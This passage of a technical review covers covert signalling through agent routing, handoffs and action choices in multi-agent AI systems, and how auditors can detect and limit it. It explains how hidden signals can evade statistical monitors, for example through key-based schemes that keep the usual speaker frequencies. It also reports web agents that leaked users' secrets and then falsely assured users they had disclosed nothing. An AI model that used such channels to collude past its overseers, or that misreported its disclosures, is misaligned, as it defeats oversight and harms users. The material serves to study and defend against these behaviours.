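A positive result is also hard to interpret, because useful actions normally depend on what the agent has read. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 constructed cases to separate influence from permission. In each case, the user had authorised an action, such as a transfer to Alice, and the researchers changed only whether a necessary detail, such as her account number, came from the user or from a legitimate tool. In all 24 cases, getting the detail from the tool moved a score based on removing sources towards the range that indicates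 an attack. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user had not authorised.

*AttriGuard* (2026) is meant to flag a call only if outside content influenced it more than the user's task warrants. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on matched actions, it blocked 47.1% of the authorised ones and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

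In the clinic's handoff, too, a counterfactual test may show that the choice of oncology depends on the file, but the dependence is the same whether the assistant wants to help the patient or inform reception. An auditor can still use such tests to find which routing decisions depend on a secret, and then check who can see those decisions.

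## What experiments show about action choice as a carrier

An auditor can calculate how much information a transition graph lets agents send, but only an experiment can show how much they could send in practice. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment for speaker selection or handoffs. None of the experiments on steering gave a sender a secret and tested how much of it a receiver could read from the routing.

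The closest measurements come from research on proving who owns an agent. A company may want to prove that a log of actions came from its own agent, for instance because it suspects a competitor of copying the agent. A behavioural watermark encodes the owner's identifier in the agent's choices of action, and someone with a secret key can check for it later. This breaks no security policy, since the owner is entitled to mark its own agent, but it poses the same technical problem as a covert channel. A reader has to recover a message from a sequence of choices that still gets the work done.

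### Biased choices and faithful draws

In the simplest watermark, the software uses a secret key at each step to divide the possible actions into two halves, then makes one half more likely. Over a long log, the favoured actions appear more often than chance would explain.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, tested a version that multiplies the odds of a favoured action against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. Suppose an agent looking for a cup would open the right cupboard nine times in ten and the wrong one once in ten. If the key happens to favour the wrong cupboard, its probability becomes

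0.1 × 7.4 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 7.4) ≈ 0.45

The agent now opens the wrong cupboard almost half the time, and a long task offers many chances for such mistakes.

AgentMark itself leaves the probabilities alone. Its software draws each action at random, according to how likely the agent considers each option. A random draw needs random numbers, and AgentMark replaces them with numbers that depend on the identifier but look random to anyone without the key. If an agent is equally inclined to search the web or the company archive, a coin toss could settle the matter. A digit from an encrypted message does just as well, because encrypted digits look like coin tosses, and each tool still gets half of the calls. The same principle extends to unequal probabilities. For every option b,

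Pr(the marked agent chooses b) = P(b)

where P(b) is the probability that the agent gave to b. The identifier affects which choice the agent makes at a particular step, but not how often it makes each choice in the long run. The entropy of the choice is again the ceiling.

### Success rates and bits per step

Huang and colleagues compared an unmarked agent with agents carrying each kind of watermark, using the model DeepSeek-Chat and two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating an object and putting it on a table. ToolBench is a set of requests that need calls to real web services.

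| Tasks | Success, unmarked | Success, biased | Success, AgentMark | AgentMark, bits per step | AgentMark, bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, standard set | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 1.19 | 25.5 |
| Household chores, different mix | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Tool use | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% | 0.49 | 4.9 |

On the standard chores, the biased agent also needed 26.1 steps for a successful task, compared with 19.7 for the unmarked one. Much of the loss in performance came from the longest chore, moving two objects, where success fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. On the other two sets of tasks, bias lowered the success rate by only 2.3 and 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The evidence that biased choices do serious harm therefore comes mainly from one set of tasks.

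Tool use is probably the better guide to routing, because choosing the next agent is more like choosing a tool than choosing a cupboard. AgentMark carried 0.49 bits per step in tool use, between the 0.21 bits for the finance agent's questions and the 0.694 bits that AG2's five-agent graph allows. An average tool task carried fewer than five bits, so even the short eight-bit identifier in this experiment usually needed more than one task.

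On steps where AgentMark could carry anything, it reached between 57% and 76% of the entropy ceiling, depending on the type of task. An auditor who treated that ceiling as the actual capacity would overestimate what the scheme can carry, but by less than a factor of two on those steps.

Capacity also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, AgentMark carried 2.28 bits per step on the standard chores, almost twice as many as with DeepSeek-Chat, and 0.78 bits per step on tool use. Success on the standard chores fell from 70.6% to 67.8%, which could be due to chance, and rose slightly on the other two sets.

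In a third test, each run had ten agents simulating users of a social network, five of them watermarked. They chose between actions such as posting, liking and following. The watermark remained readable, and a language model that judged the agents' behaviour found little loss of quality. However, the agents chose only their own actions, not which of them would act next.

Short logs can also produce false matches. In a simulation with a 128-bit identifier, Huang and colleagues found that unwatermarked logs with exactly 128 recovered bits passed the check 60.6% of the time. With eight more bits, the rate fell below 1%. An auditor who finds an apparent message in a few dozen handoffs should be cautious for the same reason.

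### Which probabilities stay the same

AgentMark preserves the action probabilities that the model outputs when prompted for them. An ordinary agent outputs only its next action, and how often it actually picks each action may differ from the probabilities it would list.

Huang and colleagues tested whether asking an agent to list probabilities before choosing an action affects its success rate. On the standard chores, an agent that chose directly succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 89.5% for an unmarked agent that listed probabilities first. They suggest that listing encourages the model to consider its options more carefully. On tool use, the two agents were almost equal, at 59.6% and 59.9%. They regard the small gap between marked and unmarked agents as indirect evidence that the stated probabilities reflect the model's tendencies. But both the marked and unmarked agents listed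 probabilities, and agents with the same success rate can still make different choices.

In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) obtained probabilities from a model in two ways and compared the entropy at each step. The correlation was only 0.13. A scheme can therefore reproduce the stated probabilities perfectly and still change the agent's normal pattern, which matters to a monitor who knows that pattern.

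### Reworded situations

Paraphrasing doesn't affect a receiver who needs only the order of speakers. AgentMark's decoder must also know the probabilities behind each choice and reproduce the numbers that determined the draw.

Huang and colleagues tested how fragile this is by having a language model reword the description of the agent's situation at 2,326 steps of household chores, without adding or removing facts. The agent chose the same action as before in only 49% of steps, and the decoder recovered the right bits in 16.8%. Ji and colleagues point out that the test's code kept each step's key fixed, so the failures came from changes in the agent's probabilities. In normal use, the key also depends on the logged context, so rewording that context could also disrupt decoding by changing the key. Some of the change may be ordinary variation, since the stated probabilities also differed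 slightly between repeated runs of the same task.

The 49% figure is relevant to group chats where the selector reads paraphrased messages. If selectors are as sensitive to wording as this agent was, paraphrasing would often change who speaks next. But a selector choosing from a short list of clearly different roles may well be less sensitive than an agent choosing from dozens of household actions, and nobody seems to have tested this.

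The result also suggests a trade-off for anyone who signals through routing. In the takeover example, the legal agent's name always means approval. That code survives any rewording of the log, but it makes the legal agent speak more often when the board has approved. AgentMark avoids such a shift, but anyone decoding its signal needs a nearly exact copy of the context in which the agent made each choice.

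### Missing steps

Logs often lack some steps because a platform deleted them or a recording failed. In *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier watermarks for treating each step as a separate trial. The problem is clearest in Agent Guide, an older scheme that uses the step's number to decide which actions to favour. If the third action is missing from the log, the detector treats the fourth as the third and checks it and every later action against the wrong rule.

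An and colleagues make the favoured actions depend on the three actions before them. This puts the signal in the order of the actions, so the detector can check any surviving stretch of the log without knowing its original position. A missing action can spoil at most four checks, its own and those on the next three actions.

The experiments covered ToolBench, ALFWorld and a simulated social network, with three small open models in each. The detector found the watermark in all nine combinations at a 1% significance level, though only barely in one. Detection stayed nearly perfect when a small share of the actions was missing and declined gradually as more went missing, whereas Agent Guide's detection collapsed.

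AgentMark did not reach significance in any of the nine combinations, but this comparison is weak evidence of its quality. The test checks only whether a watermark is present, and An and colleagues note that schemes for carrying a whole identifier are not normally evaluated this way. AgentMark also has its own protection against gaps, because it spreads the identifier over many steps and can decode it from any large enough set of surviving bits.

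The new method goes back to biasing choices. An and colleagues say it preserves the agents' usefulness, but they report how well the detector works and not how many tasks the agents complete.

Applied to routing, the method could hide a signal in how the choice of speaker depends on the speakers before it. The key might favour the reviewer after one sequence of speakers and the editor after another, so neither would gain many turns overall. An auditor who only counts turns could then miss a signal that someone with the key can detect. However, the signal is very small. The detector needs the whole log to determine only whether the watermark is present, so its success does not show how many bits each turn could carry.

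### Renamed tools

Another weakness of the earlier schemes, according to Ji and colleagues, is that they identify each action by its exact name. If someone copies a log and renames the tool `web_search` to `find_pages`, the decoder can no longer identify the action, even though the agent did the same thing.

Researchers ran AgentMark's published code on 600 ToolBench tasks, combined the logs into 30 groups of 20, and had a language model rewrite the tools' names and descriptions.

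| Groups in which the decoder found the identifier | 64-bit identifier | 16-bit identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 77% | 97% |
| Rewritten names | 0% | 63% |
| Rewritten names, matched to the originals by meaning | 50% | 90% |

Even with the original names, seven of the 30 groups had too little capacity for the 64-bit identifier. The shorter identifier survived renaming more often because it needs fewer readable steps. The last row shows that much of the signal remained after renaming, and that the decoder mainly lacked a way to identify each tool.

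Ji and colleagues' own scheme groups tools with similar meanings and puts the watermark in the choice of group. After tools were renamed, it detected the watermark in 49% to 66% of cases across five models, compared with 5% to 17% for a similar scheme that uses exact names. On household chores, the group scheme detected it in 92% to 97% of cases and the exact-name scheme in at most 1%.

This robustness roughly halves the capacity, because the choice between two tools in the same group no longer carries information. When the tools kept their original names, the scheme detected 71% to 84% of ToolBench watermarks, while its exact-name counterpart detected 100%. Like An and colleagues' method, the scheme also biases the agent's choices. On ToolBench, the watermarked agent chose the unmarked agent's preferred action 72% to 83% of the time.

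In these experiments, the names changed after the agent had acted, and the detector saw only the altered record. A participant in a live conversation has more information. If the fact-checker becomes "Agent 4" but still checks facts, the other agents can soon work out which one it is. So renaming agents would probably hinder someone reading old logs more than an agent in the same chat.

A detected watermark is also weak evidence of who produced a log. Ji and colleagues forged sequences without the key by reusing transitions they had observed in marked logs, and their detector accepted 76% to 98% of these forgeries as the owner's, depending on the model.

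### The key and the program that draws

In all three studies, a program outside the model holds the secret key and makes or adjusts the choice. The model supplies probabilities and never handles the identifier. The person checking the watermark has the same key, the log and, for AgentMark, the probabilities at each step.

These experiments show that ordinary sequences of actions can carry a message, and that someone with the key and a good enough log can read it. A paper at the AAAI 2026 conference also treats an agent's choice of actions as a carrier. But none of the watermarking studies tests whether a model could or would signal of its own accord.

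An agent without such a program would have to remember what it wanted to send and keep its choices close to their usual frequencies over many turns. It would also need to share a convention with its receiver, which in a group chat sees the speakers' names but not the probabilities used to select them. If nobody was checking frequencies, a much simpler code than AgentMark's would be enough. The watermark results therefore set neither a lower nor an upper limit on what agents could do on their own.

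The models tested are a further limitation. AgentMark's main results come from DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other two studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. A more capable model might leave less room for a message because it is more certain of the best next step, or more room because it sees more ways to complete the task.

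### What agents reveal without a key

Agents disclose secrets through their choices even without being given a key or asked to signal. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a web browser. In each task, the agent learned a private fact about the user on one website and then had to complete a step on another. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

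In one example, the agent reads that the user holds a post in a trade union and later registers the user for a community event. It can register the user through the union, through another organisation or without naming any organisation. All three options work, but agents that had read about the union registered the user through it in 90.3% of sessions, and that choice was visible to the event's website.

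Across all 20 types of secret, agents took the action that matched the secret in 61.1% of sessions. A fixed preference for one option can't explain this, because the researchers varied the secret and an agent with such a preference would have matched it only some of the time. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent had written in its notes that it must not share the information, yet it revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent falsely assured the user in its final answer that it had disclosed nothing.

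These leaks are side channels, since nothing suggests that the agents meant to inform the website. They are still evidence about routing, because an agent also chooses a handoff after reading private data. If an agent picks the union's registration form when a neutral one would do, it may also pick a specialist whose name reveals a diagnosis when a general agent could have taken the case. A monitor who relied on the agent's notes or final answer would miss many of these disclosures.

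An observer can read some of these choices more reliably than others. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a website's owner tried to infer which of four topics an agent was researching. When the agent responded at all, the owner could identify the topic 93.8% of the time from the link it chose, but only 67.9% of the time from the order of its requests. If the four topics are equally likely, these results amount to at least 1.57 and 0.59 bits, out of a possible 2, by the formula for an unreliable selector. Order was less reliable because agents change their plans and send some requests in parallel. The order of five calls to suppliers could carry 6.9 bits in theory, but it would probably be less reliable for the same reasons. A group chat has less of this problem because its participants take turns.

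There is much less evidence on deliberate signalling. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) examined when language-model agents begin to signal through their actions in four standard games from game theory. The agents had different personalities, played either once or repeatedly, and could communicate openly, in a restricted way or not at all.

When agents can't exchange messages, they can learn only from each other's moves, much as the booking agent in the takeover example sees only who speaks. Agents that play repeatedly have time to develop a convention, whereas agents that meet once can rely only on focal points. But successful coordination in such a game would not prove that the agents had a hidden code, because an agent can often do well by copying the other player's last move. The players can also choose freely among the same few moves in every round,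 while a selector usually has to pick an agent that can do the next task.

*Despite Instructions* (September 2026) found that agents can develop signals through repeated interaction on a task, but those signals were in the wording of their messages, not the routing.

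## Detecting information hidden in routing

In the experiments on watermarks and web agents, the researchers knew the hidden information in every run, so they could check how much of it an observer recovered. An auditor of a working system also needs to know that information, because a list of speakers looks the same whether or not it depends on something one agent knew. The auditor has to compare the choice of speakers with what the agent knew over many decisions.

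### What to log

For each routing decision, the auditor needs a record of:

1. The options that the framework allowed, since a forced move can't carry a signal.
2. The choice, and whether a model, a function or a fallback made it.
3. The selector's exact input, after any filter or summary, with the model version and settings. Without these, nobody can rerun the decision.
4. What each agent privately knew at that point, including its instructions and the files and tool results it had read.

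Ordinary logs rarely go this far. AG2 Classic's message history, for example, leaves out the names that the selector could have picked instead.

Tailor's proposed checkpoint uses a fuller record of each turn, including the message, its metadata, the tool call, the timing and any action outside the conversation. Each record also contains a digest, a short code computed from what came before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. But the record has no field for private knowledge, which a leak test needs.

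A log of all the agents' private information would be a tempting target for thieves. The test only requires a record of which conversations had the same answer, so the log can replace each answer with an arbitrary code, such as A or B, and the company can store the meanings of the codes elsewhere.

### Why one transcript is not enough

In the takeover example, the finance agent's transcript contains the board's decision and a sensible question about the contract. The legal agent's transcript contains the same question and a sensible answer. Neither transcript looks suspicious, because the leak is in the correlation between the board's approval and the legal agent getting a turn. One conversation shows the two occurring together only once, which could be a coincidence.

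Suppose an auditor has the logs of 200 conversations. In each, a research agent had private access to the answer to a yes-or-no question, and one of five other agents spoke next.

| Private answer | Planner | Analyst | Editor | Reviewer | Fact-checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| No | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

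Each colleague got 40 turns, and the research agent's files contain 100 "yes" and 100 "no" answers, so neither record looks unusual on its own. The connection appears only when the auditor tabulates speakers against answers. The reviewer spoke three times as often after a "yes" as after a "no", and the fact-checker three times as often after a "no".

### Mutual information and shuffling

The basic test estimates the mutual information between the private answer and the next speaker:

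I = Σ p(s, r) log₂ [p(s, r) / (p(s) p(r))]

The planner, analyst and editor contribute nothing, because each spoke equally often after both answers. The reviewer contributes 0.15 log₂ 1.5 + 0.05 log₂ 0.5, or about 0.038 bits. The fact-checker contributes the same, so the total is about 0.075 bits per decision.

Chance alone would also produce a figure above zero. To allow for this, statisticians convert the estimate into the G statistic, where N is the number of decisions:

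G = 2N (ln 2) I

Here G is about 20.9. If the answer and the speaker were unconnected, G would average (2 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 4 and would exceed 13.28 in only 1% of samples. A value of at least 20.9 would occur in about one sample in 3,000.

These figures become unreliable when some agents rarely speak. The auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the speakers as they are, shuffling the "yes" and "no" labels among the conversations, and recalculating the mutual information. After several thousand shuffles, the share of results at least as high as the original shows how easily chance could have produced it. When a conversation contains several decisions, the auditor has to give them all the same label in each shuffle, because turns within a conversation depend on each other and treating them as separate cases would cause false alarms.

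*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar test that shuffles the agents' identities instead. This test assumes that the agents are interchangeable when nobody is colluding. That may be true of rival bidders in an auction, but a coder and a reviewer get their turns for different reasons, so shuffling the private fact is safer for routing.

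Shuffling doesn't remove connections that come from the task. Suppose a company bids for firms in several industries. Its board may approve fewer bids in heavily regulated ones, where the legal agent also has more to do. Approval would then be connected with the legal agent's turns even if nobody was signalling. The remedy is to measure only what the routing reveals beyond the legitimate task T:

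I(S; R | T) = H(R | T) − H(R | T, S)

Tailor also defines leakage as what someone who already has the permitted task information can learn about a hidden state from a transcript. In practice, the auditor makes a separate table for each industry and shuffles labels only within each table.

The task variable T should contain only things that the suspected sender could not shape, such as the user's original request. In the takeover example, the selector responds only to the kind of question the finance agent asks. An auditor who sorted the conversations by that kind of question would find no mutual information within either group, even though the booking agent can read the decision from the routing.

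### How many decisions the test needs

With a yes-or-no secret, five possible speakers and independent decisions, a leak of I bits per decision raises the average of G to about

4 + 2N (ln 2) I

For this average to reach the 1% threshold of 13.28, N must be about 9.28 / (1.386 × I). That is roughly 670 decisions for a leak of 0.01 bits per decision, and about 67 for a leak of 0.1 bits.

| Test | Average of G without a leak | 1% threshold | Decisions for 0.01 bits | Decisions for 0.1 bits |
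|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret, five speakers | 4 | 13.28 | 670 | 67 |
| The same, within each of ten kinds of task | 40 | 63.69 | 1,710 | 171 |
| A hundred possible secrets, tested separately | 4 | 23.5 | 1,410 | 141 |

The last row uses a stricter threshold for each secret, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the hundred tests at no more than 1%. An auditor who doesn't know what a sender would leak therefore needs about twice as many decisions, a modest increase for checking a hundred facts.

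An auditor should treat these numbers as minimums. When the average of G just reaches the threshold, about 44% of samples exceed it, so the test would miss the leak more often than not. Detecting the leak nine times in ten takes about 1,500 decisions if it carries 0.01 bits per decision, and about 150 if it carries 0.1 bits. Short logs are nearly useless because, with 20 decisions, chance alone produces an average estimate of about 0.14 bits, which is larger than either of these leaks.

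In the first row, N times I is about 6.7 bits at both rates. This is the total the routing has revealed by the time the average of G reaches the threshold. If a single bit can do the damage, this test mostly helps to establish that a leak has already happened.

Independent decisions are also hard to collect. A group chat with 25 turns offers 25 decisions but usually only one value of the secret, so 670 independent decisions may require 670 conversations. An auditor also has to combine evidence from separate sessions, and Ghanem warns that a detector that starts afresh with each session can miss a message spread across several. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

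If the auditor checks the log after every decision, G will eventually cross a fixed threshold by chance. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen et al., 2026) describes sequential tests that allow repeated checks. The simplest is for an auditor who suspects a particular code. For each decision, the auditor divides the probability of the observed speaker under that code by its ordinary probability, then multiplies the ratios together. If nobody is signalling, the product has an expected value of 1 however long the log becomes, and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and raise the alarm if the product reaches 100.

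If the suspected code is exactly right, the base-2 logarithm of the product grows by I bits per decision on average. At 0.01 bits per decision, it reaches log₂ 100, or 6.64, after about 664 decisions, almost the same as before. If the guess at the code is poor, the logarithm takes longer to reach that value or never does. Rose and colleagues note that sequential tests generally take longer to confirm collusion than a test whose length is fixed in advance.

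### When good routing depends on the secret

The clinic's ordinary handoffs to specialists would fail every test so far, so a positive result is only a starting point.

An auditor can learn more by replaying decisions with the private fact changed, much as counterfactual tests do for data flows:

1. Take a logged conversation and stop just before the agent with the private fact speaks.
2. Make two copies that differ only in that fact.
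3. In each copy, let the agent write its turn again and let the selector choose from the same options.
4. Repeat this many times and compare how often each agent gets the next turn.

Replaying the selector alone is enough only if the selector has access to the fact. In the takeover example it doesn't, so the auditor has to rerun the finance agent too. The legal agent would then speak 90% of the time in the copies with an approved bid and 40% of the time in the others. With about 50 reruns, half of each kind, the auditor would detect a difference that large 90% of the time, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

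Replay also works for secrets that occur only once. A company that makes one bid a year will never collect hundreds of real board decisions, but it can run replays with invented ones. Because everything else stays the same, replay removes accidental correlations, such as the one between regulated industries and the legal agent.

Replaying a run does not remove a fact's legitimate effect on the routing, such as a diagnosis determining the specialist. The results are therefore clearest for facts that should not affect the next step, such as the patient's employer. For a fact that should matter, the auditor can give the same cases to a trusted agent and check whether the audited agent's routing depends on the fact more than the trusted agent's does. This comparison is weaker evidence because two honest agents may also route differently. A replay can also be misleading if the provider has updated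 the model since the original run.

### A ceiling on detection

Ghanem derives a limit on what any monitor can detect from the agents' observable behaviour alone. The three-step argument compares the probability distribution over logs in normal operation, P, with the distribution in operation with a hidden signal, Q.

1. Any test amounts to a list of logs that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate α is the probability of that list under P, and its detection rate is the probability of the same list under Q.
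2. The total variation between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of logs. The detection rate can therefore exceed α by at most the total variation.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence ε of the signalling distribution from the cover distribution.

Together these give

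detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy D(P‖Q), which measures how far apart the distributions P and Q are. It is expressed in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). If ε is zero, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. In Ghanem's example, a sender who keeps ε at 0.005 nats keeps every test's detection rate within five percentage points of its false-alarm rate.

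How well this limit protects the sender depends on the length of the log. Ghanem's 0.005 nats is the divergence per decision, and divergence adds up over independent decisions. After 100 decisions it reaches 0.5 nats, and the detection rate can be at most 50 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. After 400, the formula no longer limits the detection rate. Ghanem also concludes that there is always some rate of signalling below which black-box detection fails. The ceiling alone doesn't establish this for a log of unlimited length, unless the sender can match normal behaviour exactly.

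Gaps in the log make hidden information harder to detect. If every message contributes equally and independently to the divergence, a monitor who sees only a quarter of the messages has a quarter of the divergence, which halves the margin by which the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

The maximum detection rate depends on what the monitor can observe, which is the best argument for logging private knowledge. In the 200 conversations, every colleague had the same number of turns. If that is also the normal pattern, a monitor who sees only the speakers' names has nothing to detect. For an auditor who also has the private answers, the divergence per decision equals the mutual information. At 0.01 bits per decision, this auditor can detect the channel at most about 20% of the time after ten decisions, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That limit rises as the log grows.

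Pooling many decisions won't reveal a link between the answers and the speakers if the agents share a secret key that changes what each speaker's name means from one decision to the next. Methods that preserve the usual distribution of speaker choices do this. Replaying a single decision many times could still expose the signal if the key stays the same in every rerun, because each name then keeps its meaning.

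Ghanem also outlines a detector that combines five kinds of evidence, including mutual information across runs and the sequence of tool calls. Ghanem states that the numbers in the paper's result tables are placeholders awaiting measurement. The paper contains a proof and a plan for an experiment, but no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

### Detectors that researchers have tested

Other researchers have tested general collusion detectors that examine outcomes, repeated runs or model internals. None of these tests appears to have used speaker choice or handoffs as the signal.

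*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the outcomes when agents divide up software tickets, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. Each task has a known score, so the researchers could calculate regret, the reward that agents lose compared with the best available choice. The paper calls it a coalition advantage when two suspected partners have less regret than everyone else.

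The researchers gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared the results with runs without the channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. A language model that read the conversations raised its collusion score by at least one point, on a scale from 0 to 5, for only two of them. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models. The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel made no difference and increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 11 of the 19 models would show an increase about a third of the time, and at least 15 would show one about 1% of the time.

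The agents in *Colosseum* spoke in rotation, so the choice of speaker could not carry hidden information. The ticket task comes closer to routing, because the agents settle who does which job, but regret measures who benefits and not what an observer learns. A sender who signals by choosing between two equally suitable reviewers causes no regret. Even collusion for profit can leave overall regret at its normal level, as in the hospital task, where coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies could follow instructions to favour themselves covertly without raising it. The method also assumes that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect.

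*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) comes closest to the basic test in this section. Ghanem describes it as a black-box detector that uses mutual information across runs and was tested without tools and against a fixed family of codes. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) write in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the tests in *Audit the Whisper* work on text and on groups that stay the same from run to run. Applying the method to routing would mean replacing text features with the next speaker's name.

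Rose and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In their benchmark, NARCBench, they train probes on 50 committee discussions in which some agents have instructions to collude, then test them on other tasks, including a blackjack game in which partners count cards and signal to each other in public. For each of four open models, the best way of combining the agents' scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game. AUROC is the chance that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

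In principle, a probe could work for any carrier, because it examines the sender's internals rather than the signal. It would have to be on the right agent, though. The selector in the takeover example isn't hiding anything, so a probe on it would find nothing. The auditor also needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally allow. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that had developed without instructions. In one such environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

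Mohsin and Rahman's retest suggests the near-perfect scores overstate what such probes can do. They ran 1,000 collusion attempts in committees and 1,900 comparison runs, and scored each before the committee voted. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the NARCBench probe caught 7% of the attempts. Scoring after the vote makes detection look much easier, since simply flagging any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99.

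The researchers also included agents that were told to collude and refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench recipe on the new data could not distinguish these agents from real colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. Training with refusers as counterexamples produced a probe that caught 86% of attempts. But this probe had mostly learned to recognise the instruction, since its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

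The speaking order was fixed in advance here too, but Mohsin and Rahman also tried detecting collusion without a probe, using only position in that order, message length, number of messages and group size. Together, these four features separated colluders from agents with no instruction at an AUROC of 0.88, but colluders from refusers at only 0.54, which is close to chance. The scores don't show that position carried information, because they combine all four features. The gap between them suggests that a detector like this may pick up whether agents were told to collude rather than whether they did.

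An experiment on routing would need similar controls. Some agents should know the secret but have no code for it, and others should know both the secret and the code but choose not to signal. The researchers would also have to score the receiver's guess before a later event, such as a meeting with the lawyers, revealed the answer.

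## Removing or narrowing the channel

Testing the logs usually reveals a leak only after several bits have escaped, which is too late to protect a one-bit secret. A developer can act sooner by removing one of the conditions that make a covert channel possible. The shared convention is the hardest to remove, because nobody can list every convention that two copies of the same model would arrive at without communicating. It is easier to remove the choice between options, the sender's influence on that choice, or the receiver's view of it.

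Each defence limits flexible routing, which systems have for good reasons. The comparisons below start from a free choice among five agents, which carries 2.32 bits per turn.

### Taking away the choice

A fixed rotation reduces the capacity of speaker selection to zero. It also gives turns to agents with nothing to add while the agent that the others need waits. *Consilience* (2026) measured this loss in group discussions where the agents hold different information. A controller decides what the discussion needs next and picks a speaker to match, such as a dissenter to argue out a disagreement or a quiet agent to supply new evidence. On average, a turn by a randomly chosen speaker made the discussion worse. A fixed rotation improved the discussion much less per turn than matched speakers did, although it did marginally better on a second measure, which compares each speaker with the best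 one available.

For longer jobs, a developer can fix the whole workflow in advance. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running 650 business procedures. In one, a model writes the complete workflow before it sees any inputs, and ordinary code then runs it. In the other, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Choosing step by step was more accurate for every model, by 8.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol (both with reasoning on), and by 40.7 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it needed 23 times as many model calls on average. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this kind of extra computation an "agentic tax".

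Setting only the route in advance would probably reduce accuracy less than the gaps suggest. When Liu and colleagues let three models revise their workflows, 93% of the gain came from repairing workflows that were invalid from the start. Most of these had faulty tool arguments or faulty references between steps. A developer could set only the order of the agents and let each one fill in its own arguments when its turn comes.

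Showing the models the actual inputs before they wrote the workflow lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average across six models. A developer can therefore keep private data away from the planning model with little effect on accuracy, and the plan then can't depend on a secret in that data. Which branch of the plan runs can still depend on the secret, as in other plan-first designs.

Fixed workflows do worst when the right next step depends on what an earlier step finds. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) tested fixed pipelines that search for evidence to answer questions. A second search for every question raised F1, a score for answer quality between 0 and 1, from 0.163 to 0.170 but nearly doubled the running time. Adding a verification step instead gave worse results and used more resources. Some questions needed the extra work and others could be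 answered from the first piece of evidence, but a fixed pipeline runs the same steps for all of them.

A system can sometimes hide which cases needed extra work by doing that work for all of them. In *DynaFlow* (2026), a main agent either answers a question directly or sends it through a workflow of sub-agents. It answered 47% of questions directly and got 87.94% right overall. When forced to use a workflow every time, it got 88.08% right but used about 4.2 sub-agents per question, up from 2.4. Removing this choice increased computation and barely changed accuracy, but the main agent could still signal through its choice of workflow.

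A transition graph narrows the choice of next speaker but doesn't remove it. In an arithmetic example from AG2, one agent adds 1, one subtracts 1, one doubles, one halves and one repeats the number. Each agent has exactly two permitted successors, so the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix is 2 and the capacity is 1 bit per turn. The task is to turn 3 into 10. With a free choice of speaker, three turns are enough, because the adder can speak twice before the doubling agent. Under the graph, the adder can't follow itself, so the repeating agent has to speak in between and the task takes four turns. These can carry at most 4 bits, compared with 7 for three turns with a free choice.

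The order of independent tool calls doesn't matter to the task. If an agent wants quotes from five suppliers, the framework can collect all five calls and run them in alphabetical order, which removes the 6.91 bits that their order could carry. The agent then has to request all five quotes before seeing any, so it can't stop early when it gets a good one. It can still signal by leaving a supplier out.

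### Taking away the influence

A selector that reads only the user's request can't respond to anything the participants write. In the takeover example, the finance agent's closing question would no longer affect who speaks next. But the selector also couldn't take into account that a test had failed or that the legal agent was waiting for a figure. This approach works best where the request alone shows which agents the task needs. Tasks where the agents have to react to surprises suit it least.

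As a compromise, participants could report their status from a short list, such as "done", "failed", "blocked" and "needs review". A list of four values still lets a participant send up to 2 bits per turn, nearly as much as a free choice among five agents, while a list of two allows 1 bit. This doesn't work with handoffs, where the speaking agent chooses the next agent itself, unless the developer first gives that decision to a separate selector.

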